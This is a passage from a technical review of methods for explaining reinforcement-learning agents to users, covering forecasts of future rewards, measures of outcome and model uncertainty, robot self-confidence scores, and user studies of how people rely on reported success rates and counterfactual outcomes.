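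The errors were mostly underestimates, because all the value functions start at zero and an estimate that is still too low at one horizon passes its error on to the next longer one. The forecast for "trip already over" is whatever probability remains after the other events, so it comes out too high. The charts label it "terminated/unknown", so users can at least see that part of it may reflect missing knowledge.

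The experiments were all run in simulation. Ruggeri and colleagues argue that event probabilities are especially easy for people to interpret, but they measured only whether the probabilities were accurate, so the results do not show that anyone understood the taxi better.

### Splitting the Q-value by time step

Temporal reward decomposition, the method of Towers and colleagues, has the agent itself predict when rewards will arrive. For each action, the network outputs the expected discounted reward at each of the next N steps, plus one number for everything later, instead of a single Q-value. These N + 1 numbers add up to the Q-value. For the drone, flying down gives 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81, while flying up gives four zeros and 3.26. The agent adds up each list and picks the action with the larger total, so users see the same numbers that determine the choice, unlike with the taxi,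 whose forecasts are not tied to its decisions in this way.

During training, the entry for step n learns from the entry for step n − 1 in the next state. This works on data from other policies and needs no subtraction. (Ruggeri and colleagues claim that single-step outcomes cannot be learned directly from such data, but this update does it, and the same rule would work for events such as refuelling.)

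Towers and colleagues used N = 40 on Atari games. In one Space Invaders position, the agent expected a reward every 8 or 9 steps. It was confident about the first two, at steps 6 and 15, but its expectation of the fourth was spread over steps 30 to 40. In the submarine game Seaquest, they compared firing now with doing nothing. Expected reward was briefly higher for firing, then briefly higher for waiting, and after that the two were the same. The agent would evidently fire a moment later anyway, so the choice hardly mattered. Comparing the two Q-values would show the small difference but not the reason for it.

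The user still has to work out which events the rewards stand for. These Atari agents receive rewards clipped to 1, so an expected reward of 0.7 means a 70% chance of scoring. But in the taxi world, an expected reward of −10 could mean either a 10% chance of running out of fuel or a smaller loss that is guaranteed. Towers and colleagues present their examples as demonstrations and did not test them on users.

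### Aims attributed from outside

Both methods so far need access to the agent or its training environment. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) needs only recordings of what the agent did. It translates each recorded state into a few readable statements, such as "holding soup" or "pot is cooking", and counts how often each action and next state follow. These counts form a graph of what the agent does and how its environment responds.

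The user then proposes a desire the agent might have, such as delivering soup in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver onion soup. The graph gives the probability that the agent will fulfil this desire from its current state, summed over all paths of any length. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues call this probability an intention, and show it only if it exceeds a threshold that the user sets. In one state, the answer to "what do you intend to do?" is to deliver soup, with probability 0.82. The answer to "how?" is to pick up the soup, go right, go down and hand it over. The answer to "why this action?" is that it has a 0.99 probability of raising the intention by an expected 0.01, which is less useful.

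With a threshold of 0.5, the graph for one agent attributed an intention 77% of the time, with an average probability of fulfilment of 91%. In a different kitchen, agents that specialised in delivering soup were attributed an intention to do so only about 15% of the time. The 91% is calculated from the graph, not counted from later deliveries, so it depends on the graph being right. Even an agent that acted at random had a high probability of fulfilment in the rare states where random actions happened to fulfil a desire.

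The method doesn't use the reward, so it cannot distinguish an aim from a side effect. If a user proposed "run out of fuel" as a desire for the taxi that moves south, the graph would attribute that desire to the taxi with an intention of about 0.5. The method also cannot identify an aim that nobody has proposed. Periods with no attributed intention can still be informative. In one run the graph attributed no intention for about 80 steps, and the researchers found that both pots were full and the agent was waiting for a plate that its partner did not pass.

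### Announced actions

An agent can also state its next actions directly. In *Temporally Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees*, Hirota, Sane and Paleja (2026) train policies that output ten actions at every step, and compare two ways of using them.

In the first, Temporal Ensemble, the agent carries out a weighted average of the actions that its last ten announcements assigned to the present moment. Older announcements count for less. With the weights that Hirota and colleagues chose, the newest announcement counts for 26% and the nine earlier ones together for 74%, including 2% for the oldest. In the second, Temporal Prediction, the agent carries out only the first action and displays the other nine. Training rewards it for displaying actions that it then takes. The display is a forecast of the agent's behaviour, and the agent can still react to something unexpected.

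This freedom matters in unpredictable surroundings. In a simulated moon landing with strong wind, decision trees that Hirota and colleagues trained from scratch scored 161 with the averaging method and 229 with the display method, compared with 248 for trees without announcements. Starting from trees copied from a trained neural network closed most of the gap. The announcements also made the trees much bigger, from about 75 parameters to between 440 and 506 in this task, which is a problem because people can only read small trees.

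Most users can learn little from a list of ten thruster settings, so Hirota and colleagues ran the announced actions through a model of the lander to predict whether they would end in a crash. The predictions were right in 65 of 96 test landings. The check caught 15 of the 17 crashes, about 7 steps ahead, but raised 29 false alarms, so only a third of its warnings were justified. Always predicting a safe landing would have been right 79 times but would never have warned of a crash. These landings were also simulated, and the claim that such announcements raise users' confidence remains untested.

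### Choosing a horizon

When an agent announces its next ten actions, the user can check the announcement ten steps later and can soon judge how far to rely on future ones. The user can check a forecast of the drop-off only once per trip. Nearer events are also easier to predict, as the Space Invaders agent's expectations illustrate. A short horizon is often enough for someone deciding whether to take over the controls.

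A forecast can fail to explain a detour if it is too short. The taxi with fuel 9 refuels in steps 4 to 12 and doesn't reach its passenger before step 18. A 12-step forecast would show it driving to the petrol station but not what the fuel is for, and a 10-step list of actions might not include all of the refuelling. The horizon has to extend to the event that makes the detour worthwhile. A developer can find the necessary horizon by running the policy many times and noting when the main rewards arrive. The taxi's last drop-offs fall around step 29, so the 30 steps that Ruggeri and colleagues used were barely enough.

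Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues avoid the choice by using no horizon. The drawback is that a forecast such as "will deliver soup, probability 0.82" does not include a time, so a user who is still waiting after 100 steps cannot tell whether the forecast was wrong or the soup is late.

Towers and colleagues let developers group steps. With a group size of five, six numbers cover 30 steps. The user loses the exact timing, but this matters little for events that the agent can't time precisely. A developer could show the next ten steps singly and later ones in groups. The last number in their list, the expected reward beyond the horizon, is also useful with a short forecast. For the taxi with fuel 9, the first 12 steps would show only negative rewards, and a positive last number would indicate that the agent expects the detour to bring reward later.

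## Measuring how uncertain the predicted outcomes are

A forecast such as "the taxi will run out of fuel at step 6 with probability 0.5" could be based on thousands of trips or on only two. Users need to know which, because the next few trips might completely change a forecast based on only two.

Two kinds of uncertainty are involved. Outcome uncertainty is the spread of results that would remain even if the agent knew every transition probability exactly, because the world itself is random. Model uncertainty is doubt about those probabilities, and more data would reduce it. (Many papers call the first aleatoric and the second epistemic.)

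### The same crash rate from 5 trips and from 500

Suppose one delivery robot has taken the short corridor 5 times and crashed twice, and another has taken it 500 times and crashed 200 times. Both have crashed at a rate of 0.4. If every crash rate between 0 and 1 was equally plausible beforehand (a uniform prior), after c crashes in n trips the plausible rates follow a Beta distribution with parameters c + 1 and n − c + 1. The table uses the distribution's mean as the estimate and its middle 95% as the interval.

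| | 2 crashes in 5 trips | 200 crashes in 500 trips |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated crash rate | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 95% interval for the crash rate | 0.12 to 0.78 | 0.36 to 0.44 |
| Value of the short route over that interval | −7.5 to 5.6 | −0.9 to 0.8 |
| Crash-free trips in a row that would bring the estimate below 0.2 | 9 | 504 |

The long route is worth 4 points, and the best route changes at a crash rate of 0.2. Only the first robot's interval includes 0.2, so more data might change its decision but almost certainly not the second robot's. For the first robot, the probability that the true rate is below 0.2 is about 10%. The extra trips needed to collect more data may not be worth making, because if the true rate is 0.4, each one earns 4 points less on average than the long route.

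The outcome uncertainty is practically the same for both robots. At a crash rate of 0.4, a trip through the short corridor is worth 0 on average, but each trip is worth either 8 or −12. The second robot's 500 trips don't help it predict how the next one will end.

An owner who reads "60% chance of delivery" can't tell which robot the figure comes from, and so can't tell whether more trials would be useful. The interval would help, but it assumes that the crash rate is constant and the trips are independent. If both crashes happened on one wet afternoon, the five trips contain even less information than the interval suggests.

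### Rollouts, ensembles and held-out data

Developers can measure outcome uncertainty by running the policy through the transition model many times and counting how often each result occurs. Adding more of these rollouts gives a more precise estimate of the model's probabilities, but doesn't make the model more accurate. With 10,000 rollouts and a modelled crash rate of 0.4, the simulated rate will nearly always fall between 0.39 and 0.41. This estimate looks more precise than one from 500 real trips, even if the model was learned from only five trips.

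To measure model uncertainty, the developer needs several models that are all plausible given the data. For a single crash rate, the developer can draw values from the Beta distribution. For neural networks, the developer usually trains an ensemble instead, using different random starting weights or different resamples of the data for each network, and measures how much the networks' predictions differ. Resampling the five trips gives crash rates with a standard deviation of 0.22, compared with 0.02 for the 500 trips.

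The two kinds of uncertainty add up to the total. If p is the crash rate in one model, then

total variance = average of p(1 − p) over the models + variance of p between the models.

The first term is outcome uncertainty and the second is model uncertainty. With the Beta distributions above, the total is 0.245 after 5 trips and 0.240 after 500. Model uncertainty accounts for 0.031 of the first total and 0.0005 of the second. A display of only the total would look almost the same for both robots, so the two terms have to be shown separately.

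*Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) mentions two agents that already use ensemble disagreement. Plan2Explore treats it as a reward for exploring, and MOReL stops an imagined rollout when the disagreement gets too large. But all members of an ensemble learn from the same data and can make the same mistake. If a robot makes five trips without a crash, every resample contains zero crashes and the models agree perfectly. With the uniform prior, the same five trips give an interval from 0.004 to 0.46, which still includes 0.2.

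Rollouts and ensembles don't show whether the resulting probabilities are right, so the developer compares forecasts with outcomes that the model did not train on. If the agent is well calibrated, it crashes on about 40% of the trips for which it forecast a 40% chance of a crash. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) recommends the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, but the score also depends on how random the events are. A forecast of 0.4 scores 0.24 on average when the true rate is 0.4, but 0.17 when the true rate is 0.05, even though the forecast is wrong there. In the corridor with a true rate of 0.05, the correct forecast would have scored about 0.05. Brier scores are therefore only comparable between forecasts of the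 same events.

Good calibration on average can also hide errors in particular situations. Suppose the robot crashes on 10% of trips when the floor is dry and 70% when it is wet, and the floor is wet half the time. A constant forecast of 40% is then calibrated overall, but it is 30 percentage points too high on dry days and 30 too low on wet ones. Robot A avoids the short corridor, so there are no new trips there to check its forecast against.

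### Scoring the outcomes against a standard

Israelsen and colleagues' Factorized Machine Self-Confidence divides an agent's confidence into five factors. It is meant to help a supervisor decide whether to give the agent a task.

| Factor | Question it would answer for the delivery robot |
|---|---|
| Expected outcomes | Are the predicted results good enough for the owner? |
| Solver quality | Given its model, did the robot find a plan close to the best one? |
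| Model and data validity | Does the modelled crash rate agree with the recorded trips? |
| Alignment with the user's intent | Does the owner really care about the carpet? |
| Past experience | How did the robot do on this route and on similar ones? |

Israelsen and colleagues give working formulas for the first two and discuss how developers might compute the others.

The outcome score starts from a standard z\*, the lowest result that the user would accept. The agent simulates the task many times. Let G be the average amount by which the results exceed z\*, counting zero for runs that fall short, and let L be the average shortfall, counting zero for runs that meet the standard. In the simplest version,

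score = (G − L) / (G + L),

which runs from −1 (every run falls short) to 1 (every run exceeds the standard).

Suppose the owner of Robot A sets the standard at 4, the value of the long route. At the modelled crash rate of 0.4, the short corridor yields 8 with probability 0.6 and −12 with probability 0.4. So G = 0.6 × (8 − 4) = 2.4, L = 0.4 × (4 + 12) = 6.4, and the score is −0.45. The score would rise to 0 at a crash rate of 0.2, and to 0.65 at a crash rate of 0.05.

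The score depends heavily on the standard. If the owner only wants to break even (z\* = 0), Robot A's score for the short corridor rises to 0, and the long route scores 1 because it always yields 4. At a crash rate of 0.05, the short corridor would score only 0.85 even though it yields 7 on average, so the score doesn't show which plan is better. The score also ignores scale, so an even chance of winning or losing 1 point scores the same as an even chance of winning or losing 100. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest variants that give large deviations more weight.

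Israelsen and colleagues use the running example of a truck that delivers doughnuts while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. In 10,000 simulated runs on one road network, the gang caught the truck slightly more often than the truck got through, so the score was negative. The truck was already following the best possible policy for its model, so the roads made the task hard. On a network with more escape routes, the score was much higher, but it fell to −1 there when the planner stopped before finding a good policy. A supervisor who saw only the −1 might blame the roads. They therefore recommend showing this score together with the solver-quality score, which compares the plan's results with those of a stronger reference planner.

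The outcome score is calculated as if the transition model were correct. If both robots' models give a crash rate of 0.4, both robots score −0.45, whether the model was learned from 5 trips or 500. The model-validity factor is supposed to account for the quality of the model. Israelsen and colleagues propose to treat it as a goodness-of-fit test, which measures how probable the recorded experience would be if the model were right.

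Such a test can show that a model conflicts with the data, but not that there is too little data. A crash rate of 0.4 fits two crashes in five trips best. A rate of 0.2 would also pass, since it produces two or more crashes in 26% of five-trip records, and at that rate the two routes are equally good. The interval in the first table is more informative here. The test also can't be used when a robot is new to a building, because there are no records yet.

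Israelsen and colleagues chose a bounded scale because users can read it without knowing the distribution behind it, and they translated the scores into verbal reports for their studies with human supervisors. A developer can show all the factors or only the lowest. A useful report also gives the conditions under which it holds. In one of their examples, the truck can avoid the gang over 80 km with 200 kg of doughnuts at up to 50 km/h, provided the roadside sensors stay between 0 and 30 °C.

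The translation is easy to get wrong. One of the paper's test cases is an even chance of gaining 25 or losing 5, which scores 2/3. Israelsen and colleagues interpret this as an agent that is "fairly likely" to exceed the standard, but its chance of doing so is one half. The score is high because the possible gain is large. An owner who reads Robot A's −0.45 as "probably won't deliver" would make the opposite mistake, because the modelled chance of delivery is 60%.

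### Confident predictions in unfamiliar states

All these calculations can fail in states that the agent has never visited. Ordinary training doesn't ensure that a neural network is less confident when it has fewer similar training examples, so it may be very confident about something entirely new. This can happen even if the state and action are each familiar and only their combination is new. Long rollouts make this overconfidence more likely because their errors accumulate.

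Wen and colleagues demonstrated the failure in a simulated maze. They trained world models with one room sealed off, then opened it. The room had familiar walls in an unfamiliar arrangement. They measured how often a view from the new room received a higher uncertainty than a view from the known part of the maze, where 0.5 is chance. For DreamerV3, the result was 0.31 using the spread of the model's own prediction and 0.21 using disagreement among three separately trained models. Both measures of uncertainty were usually lower in the new room, so a user who relied on either would have trusted the model more there than in the places it had trained on.

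Wen and colleagues' own method, the Lucid World Model (September 2026), attaches a doubt to each predicted transition. For each part of the next state, the network outputs an amount of evidence for every possible value. If S is the total evidence, the doubt is

u = W / (W + S),

where W is a constant, usually 2. In a simple table the evidence is just the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state. The doubt would be 2/7, or 0.29, after the robot's 5 trips and 0.004 after 500, which the method rounds up to its minimum of 0.01. For a combination that the agent has never tried, the doubt is 1.

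A neural network doesn't keep such counts. Wen and colleagues prove that fitting its predictions to the data won't produce them, because many different evidence totals give the same prediction. They therefore add a penalty that pulls the evidence towards zero unless it is needed to fit the observed transitions.

According to Wen and colleagues' analysis, the penalty makes the doubt settle well above the count-based value if every possible outcome has occurred. For the delivery robot, with only two outcomes, crash and no crash, the doubt would be at least 0.86 after 5 trips and 0.80 after 500, so outcome uncertainty would obscure the difference in experience. The problem largely disappears if at least one possible value never occurs, which is more plausible in the models they tested, where each part of the state has 16 or 32 possible values. A developer who applies the method to a few simple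 events should check for this problem.

The method then converts doubt into trust and multiplies it along the path. The trust in one step is (1 − u)/0.99, where u is the step's doubt, so a step with the minimum doubt has full trust. Suppose an eight-step rollout has a doubt of 0.40 at steps 3 and 4 and the minimum elsewhere. The cumulative trust is 1 for the first two steps, 0.61 at the third, and 0.37 from the fourth onward. Steps 5 to 8 may be familiar, but they start from a state that the agent might never reach. The agent gives less weight to rewards predicted on such paths, and can turn back if its trust drops sharply.

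In the opened maze, the new measure scored between 0.77 and 0.96 on four different world models. At 0.77, a familiar view still received the higher doubt in 23% of comparisons. When Wen and colleagues replaced the actions in imagined rollouts with random ones, the doubt rose in all 16 combinations of model and task, by anywhere from 15% to more than fivefold. In a simulated running task, an alarm based on doubt went off before each of 20 falls, typically four steps ahead, while an alarm based on the spread of the prediction missed all of them. They also report that an agent that acted on its doubt reached a goal in 190 steps instead of 362, but this result comes from a single pair of runs.

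During one training run, the doubt about the next step halved while the prediction error fell almost 25-fold, so the numbers are not probabilities of error. A trust of 0.37 doesn't mean that the path has a 37% chance of being right. A developer who wanted to display it as a percentage would first have to calibrate it.

### Enough certainty for one decision

A model can be quite inaccurate and still lead to the right choice. If the robot's true crash rate is 0.9 and its model predicts 0.4, the long route is better at either rate. But if the true rate is 0.21 and the model predicts 0.19, this small error makes the robot choose the wrong route. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result that an arbitrarily small prediction error can reverse a decision and a very large one can leave every decision unchanged.

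Their method, also from September 2026, compares a behaviour that the world model proposes with a reference behaviour. It accepts the proposal only if

S − B − ξ > 0,

where S is the predicted benefit, B is a bound on the error that the model may have introduced and ξ allows for the limited number of simulations. Suppose a robot normally takes the short corridor and its model, with a crash rate of 0.4, proposes the long route. The predicted benefit is 4. At the lower ends of the two intervals in the first table, the benefit would be −1.6 after 5 trips and 3.2 after 500. If we use the difference from 4 as B and ignore ξ, B is 5.6 in the first case and 0.8 in the second, so the robot would accept the proposal only after 500 trips.

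Zhu and colleagues calculate B from held-out cases. In the simplest version, the developer collects earlier proposals, measures how far each predicted benefit was from the real one, and sorts the errors. With 99 proposals and a permitted failure rate of 5%, B is the 95th smallest error. (The full version estimates the likely size of each proposal's error, so that B can be larger for difficult proposals.) The error on a new proposal then exceeds B with probability at most 5%, provided the new proposal comes from the same mix of situations as the old ones. A proposal for an unfamiliar building would not meet that condition. Measuring the real benefit also requires results for both behaviours, which ordinary records seldom contain.

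The 5% limit applies to all proposals, including those the method rejects. If the method accepts one proposal in ten, up to half of the accepted ones could be harmful without violating the guarantee. So it would be wrong to tell users that an accepted proposal is "95% safe".

In small simulated worlds with 16 states and 4 actions, Zhu and colleagues found that the Dual-Frontier rule reduced harmful uses of the world model from 5.1% to 0.3% of 11,520 requests. They also tested the rule on language models that call software tools, where a world model proposes changes to each call. Averaged over three benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on 63% of tasks by itself, 51% when it always adopted the proposed change, and 92% with Dual-Frontier. The best alternative rule reached 80%. For Qwen3-8B, the figures in the same order were 74%, 51%, 92% and 81%. Always adopting the proposed change was worse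 than ignoring the world model, so a predicted benefit is weak evidence if nothing is known about the model's error.

The amount of data needed to confirm a benefit grows with the inverse square of the benefit's size, so confirming a benefit half as large takes about four times as much data. For the robot, determining which route is better would take the most trips if the crash rate were very close to 0.2, but the two routes would then be worth nearly the same, so the owner would lose little by choosing the wrong one.

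Both of these 2026 methods help the agent make its own decisions. The Lucid World Model changes what the agent learns from its imagination and when it turns back, while Dual-Frontier filters proposals automatically. Their tests measure how well the agent performs. A planner can use a trust score of 0.37 correctly because a formula determines how it uses the number, but a user might mistake the score for a probability of success and intervene at the wrong moment. Developers who want to show such a measure to users still need to test it with them.

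## What users do with reported uncertainty

In most user studies of reported uncertainty, people see a single rating or percentage for the whole task before the agent starts, rather than a trust score for each step.

### Ratings before a drive

In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) asked 155 people recruited online to get a simulated robot across a grid about 30 squares long and 7 wide. Obstacles blocked the robot and craters ended the task. Debris made the robot slip onto a random neighbouring square, but only when it was driving itself. The map showed only the robot's surroundings and areas it had already explored. Participants could drive by hand, let the robot drive, switch at any time, or abort.

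Before each task, the software simulated the drive 100 times and turned the results into an outcome score of the kind Israelsen and colleagues developed. Participants saw the score as a sentence, such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal", with five possible grades from "very bad" to "very good". The formula printed in the paper can't give a score below zero, so the software must have used another version to produce the two lowest grades. Each participant received either these computed reports or grades picked at random, and had a robot that either followed its plan or chose actions at random half the time. Everyone also did a group of tasks without reports.

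The researchers measured trust by how much of the driving people left to the robot:

control proportion = (robot's moves − participant's moves) / (all moves).

The score for who drove runs from −1, when the participant makes every move, to 1, when the robot does. If the robot makes 24 moves and the participant 6, the score is 0.6. Participants took over more of the driving when the report was "bad" or "very bad" than when it was "fair" or better.

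Even with the worst reports, participants left some of the driving to the robot. Conlon and colleagues wonder whether people are biased towards using automation, but the bonus payments could also explain this. Participants started each task with 5 points and lost 5 for a failure, 3 for aborting and 0.1 for every move they made by hand. They therefore lost about 3 points if they drove the length of the grid by hand. Someone who wanted the largest bonus should have let the robot drive unless it was likely to fail more than 60% of the time.

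Teams failed less often with computed reports than without reports. The paper calls this a moderate effect, with a Cramér's V (a measure of association from 0 to 1) of 0.22, but its test statistic and sample size give a V of about 0.15, which is small. Participants also aborted more often with a report, so some of the avoided failures may have been tasks they gave up on. Whether the robot drove well mattered more, with a V of 0.35.

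The data hardly support the "small increases in self-reported trust" claimed in the abstract. Participants given computed reports rated the robot's capability and reliability slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.06 and p = 0.25). The test seems to have counted each person's answers several times, which makes differences look more certain than they are. Higher average trust is also the wrong target for an accurate report, because a "very bad" rating ought to make people trust the robot less on that task.

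### Supervisors, random reports and a physical robot

In one of the further studies that Israelsen and colleagues cite, 255 people recruited online supervised the doughnut truck. They looked at a map and decided whether to approve or cancel each delivery. They earned money for successful deliveries, paid a heavy penalty if the gang caught the truck and paid a light one for cancelling. Supervisors who received both the outcome score and the solver-quality score, expressed in words, completed more deliveries than the other groups and reported slightly more trust. Israelsen and colleagues consider this small increase in trust a good sign, because the deliveries were difficult and a large increase would have been unjustified.

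A second study, *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), compared computed reports with random ones in a navigation task. It found that self-assessments helped people recognise when they could rely on the robot, and that performance and trust improved. The comparison is important because any report, even an uninformative one, might make people more careful. In the grid-world experiment, the researchers left the random reports out of their tests of performance and trust, so this added caution could explain part of the drop in failures.

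Israelsen and colleagues also list a participant study on physical hardware. The paper they cite, *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024), contains only a demonstration of ten runs, with the first author as the supervisor. In each run, someone put a cardboard box in the robot's path, the robot reported "very bad confidence", and the supervisor steered it around the box and handed back control. The runs show that the system works, but they are no evidence of how users would react, because the supervisor had helped to design it. Conlon and colleagues call for full studies with human subjects. *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission* describes such a study, in which 21 people worked with a live robot while doing other tasks, but gives no results yet.

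### Success rates for household robots

Robot foundation models can control a robot in many different tasks, so owners will ask for tasks that nobody has tested. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied what people want to know before they let a robot try an untested task. They recruited 112 people online and excluded 11 who did not finish or repeatedly failed checks that they had read the information.

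Each participant considered 16 tasks, mostly kitchen chores, from published evaluations of three robot models. The researchers combined four kinds of information in all 16 possible ways, including none, and randomly assigned each combination to a task. Participants rated their confidence in the robot and then watched a video of it succeeding or failing, chosen at random with odds set by the robot's recorded success rate. The table shows the information for one task, moving a bottle of tea to the refrigerator door.

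| Kind of information | Example | Share of participants who found this kind useful |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated success rate | 1 in 5, or 20% | 79% |
| Estimated failure | Trying to pick up something other than the tea | 63% |
| Success rate on a similar task | 4 in 5, or 80%, for moving a can of soup | 84% |
| Failure on a similar task | Grasping the can, then stopping | 71% |

Higher reported success rates made people more confident. The rates explained about a quarter of the variation both in participants' trust and in how comfortable they would be with the robot doing the task in their home. The number of kinds of information in a report explained only about 1% of either, so extra information did little by itself to reassure people.

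Predictions improved much less. Sheidlower and colleagues counted a participant as predicting success if they agreed that they were confident the robot would succeed. Only the estimated success rate made these predictions more accurate, and participants who saw it were right 61.9% of the time. Based on the rates in the paper's appendix, always predicting success would have an expected accuracy of 66%, and predicting success only for rates above 50% would raise that to 76%. The scoring partly explains the participants' lower accuracy, because it counted a neutral answer as a prediction of failure. Even so, these results don't show that people can turn a success rate into a good prediction.

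### Why people wanted both estimates and records

The success rate on a similar task was the most popular kind of information, but it predicted success poorly on these 16 tasks. Three members of the researchers' laboratory had matched the tasks by the skills they required. For example, they matched moving soup to the refrigerator with moving tea there, but the robot succeeded in 4 of 5 attempts with soup and 1 of 5 with tea. Across all 16 tasks, the success rates on the requested task and the similar task differed by 30 percentage points on average, and a high rate on one tended to go with a low rate on the other (a correlation of about −0.5). A high rate on the similar task still made people more comfortable.

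Participants explained the appeal of these records in their written answers. Some described the records as real-world evidence and were sceptical of a robot's estimate of itself. Others preferred the estimate because it was about the task they had asked for. Real data was preferred in 31 answers and estimates in 30, and 20 participants described using one kind of information to support another. Nineteen said a record's value depended on how similar the task was. This is sensible, but a user can't easily tell that soup and tea are so different for a robot.

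Sheidlower and colleagues recommend giving users both the robot's estimated performance on the new task and its actual results on related ones. Users could then check the estimate against those results. Given the results for soup and tea, a developer should first test whether success on the related task predicts success on the new one.

### Why people wanted to know about failures

Failure descriptions did not make participants more comfortable or improve their predictions, but most found them useful. The descriptions help people judge how bad a failure would be. The robot closed the oven door and lifted the lid off a pan in 4 of 5 attempts each. In the failed attempts, the door stayed open and the robot dropped the lid back onto the pan. An owner might leave the robot alone with the oven door but want to stand nearby when it lifts the lid.

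Sheidlower and colleagues also asked 14 passers-by to watch a real robot arm put soup cans on a shelf, using a policy trained for this task rather than a foundation model. One person worried about a can falling on a ceramic floor, and another wanted to know whether a failure could damage something or hurt someone. Seven participants in the online study also wanted to know how bad a failure could be. The descriptions gave only the most likely failure, which may not be the worst, so the researchers recommend that developers report both.

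### Small samples and wrong forecasts

Sheidlower and colleagues gave every success rate as both a fraction and a percentage, such as "4/5 times, or 80% of the time", so their results can't show which format people understand better. Unlike the percentage, the fraction shows the number of attempts, which was only five for 11 of the 16 tasks. With a uniform prior, four successes in five attempts give a 95% credible interval for the success rate of 0.36 to 0.96. The study did not test whether participants relied less on a rate from five attempts than on one from twelve.

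When participants were most confident, the average estimated success rate was only about 76%. Sheidlower and colleagues suggest that people may have been overconfident, but only one of the 16 tasks had a success rate above 80%, so the average could not have been much higher whatever people thought. A test of calibration would have to ask participants for a probability and include more tasks with very high success rates.

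The study also can't show how people respond to a robot that misjudges itself, because the researchers presented the real recorded success rates as the robot's own estimates. *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams* (Norton, Admoni and colleagues, 2022) separates the robot's assessment of itself, its communication of that assessment, and the person's understanding of it. Sheidlower and colleagues made sure the first was accurate and studied the other two, but with a real robot, errors can occur in all three.

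The grid-world experiment has the better evidence on wrong forecasts, because some of its reports were random. Conlon and colleagues observed that participants tended to follow the reports whether or not they were accurate. The experimenters did not tell participants whether their reports were random or computed, and participants had only about four tasks with reports to find out. Even some of the computed reports were probably too optimistic, because the simulations, as the paper describes them, assumed that the robot would follow its plan, while some participants had a robot that chose at random half the time.

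People may discover overconfidence sooner than underconfidence. Suppose a delivery robot reports a 95% chance of getting through a short corridor without crashing, and the real chance is 60%. An owner who believes the report will see about two crashes in the first five trips. If the robot reports 60% and the real chance is 95%, the owner sends it the long way round and never learns that the report was wrong.

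### Deciding to rely on an agent and finding its error

All these reports help a user decide whether to rely on the agent, but they are much less useful for finding errors in its transition model. Robots A and B both take the long corridor, where they are certain to deliver. A success report would therefore be "very good" for both, and the owner would be right to rely on them. But each robot earns the owner 3 points less per trip than it would by taking the short corridor, and the report doesn't show this. Israelsen and colleagues make a similar distinction. Their scores assess whether an agent's decision process is adequate for a task but don't explain its decisions.

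Checking the transition model itself comes closer to diagnosing the problem. The robot in the cardboard-box demonstration repeatedly compared its position with the positions its world model had predicted. Its model-quality score is the total probability the model gave to positions less likely than the observed one, so the score is near 1 for an expected position and near 0 for a surprising one. Over 20 runs per condition, the score averaged 0.91 when the robot drove over sandbags that were in its model, 0.60 when the sandbags were missing from the model, and 0.26 when an unexpected box blocked the way.

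A supervisor can tell from a low score that something in the model is wrong, but not what. A slipping wheel could lower the score just as sandbags do. As Conlon and colleagues put it, the score indicates when the robot's competence may have changed but not how. The score also covers only what the robot experiences, so Robot A's would stay high as long as the robot avoided the short corridor.

The owner would learn more by asking Robot A for its chance of delivery through the short corridor. The robot would answer 60%, which is obviously wrong to someone who knows that crashes there are rare. A single probability is enough here only because a crash is the only thing that can prevent the delivery. In the simulated taxi world of Ruggeri and colleagues, a user who reads that the direct trip has a 93% chance of success might doubt the figure but not know which part of the model to check. The event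 forecasts would let the user check the traffic estimate separately.

Failure descriptions can help in the same way. One of the household robots moved a salt shaker in 75% of attempts and sometimes tried to pick up the wrong object. Another lifted an orange out of a bowl in 80% of attempts and sometimes failed to grasp it. The success rates are similar, but the first failure suggests a problem with recognising objects and the second a problem with gripping them. Sheidlower and colleagues asked participants how confident and comfortable they felt, and Conlon and colleagues measured failures, trust and control. Neither group asked participants to work out which of the robot's beliefs was wrong.

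## Showing how a different action or a different world would change the outcome

An owner who asks why Robot A doesn't take the short corridor may want to know what would happen if it did, which requires a simulation of that action. The owner may instead want to know what about the corridor leads to a bad result, which requires a model of causes and effects, or what would have to change before the robot would go that way, which requires a description of a situation in which it would.

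### Two outcomes side by side

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) presents COViz, a method that shows users what another action would have led to. COViz forces the agent to take its second-best action once and then lets the policy continue. The bonus that van der Waa and colleagues use keeps the agent on the user's suggestion for longer. On a simulated motorway, the user watches the agent's green car drive on while a red rectangle moves away from it to show where the car would have gone. COViz follows both paths for seven steps.

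A drive contains far too many decisions to show them all, so COViz ranks them by

importance = | V(end of the chosen path) − V(end of the alternative path) |,

where V is the agent's own estimate of how much reward it can still collect. In the user studies, people saw four high-ranking decisions for each agent.

Amitai and colleagues trained three agents that received different rewards for driving fast, changing lanes and keeping to the right-hand lane. Participants had to work out which of two rewards each agent prioritized. Some participants saw the side-by-side outcomes, some saw bars showing how much each kind of reward contributes to an action's Q-value, and some saw both. The table shows the share of correct answers.

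| What participants saw | First study (115 people) | Second study (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Videos of the agent only | 31% | not included |
| Side-by-side outcomes | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Both | 64% | 63% |

The combination was significantly better than either explanation alone. Practice may have helped in the second study, where everyone saw the combination last, but not in the first, where each person saw only one kind of explanation. Amitai and colleagues also write that each explanation alone was better than guessing. This can be true only if participants had more answers to choose from than the two in the example question, since guessing between two is right half the time.

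In the second study, 28 of the 49 participants ranked the side-by-side outcomes first, and 26 ranked the combination last even though it helped participants most. Amitai and colleagues think the combination demanded too much attention.

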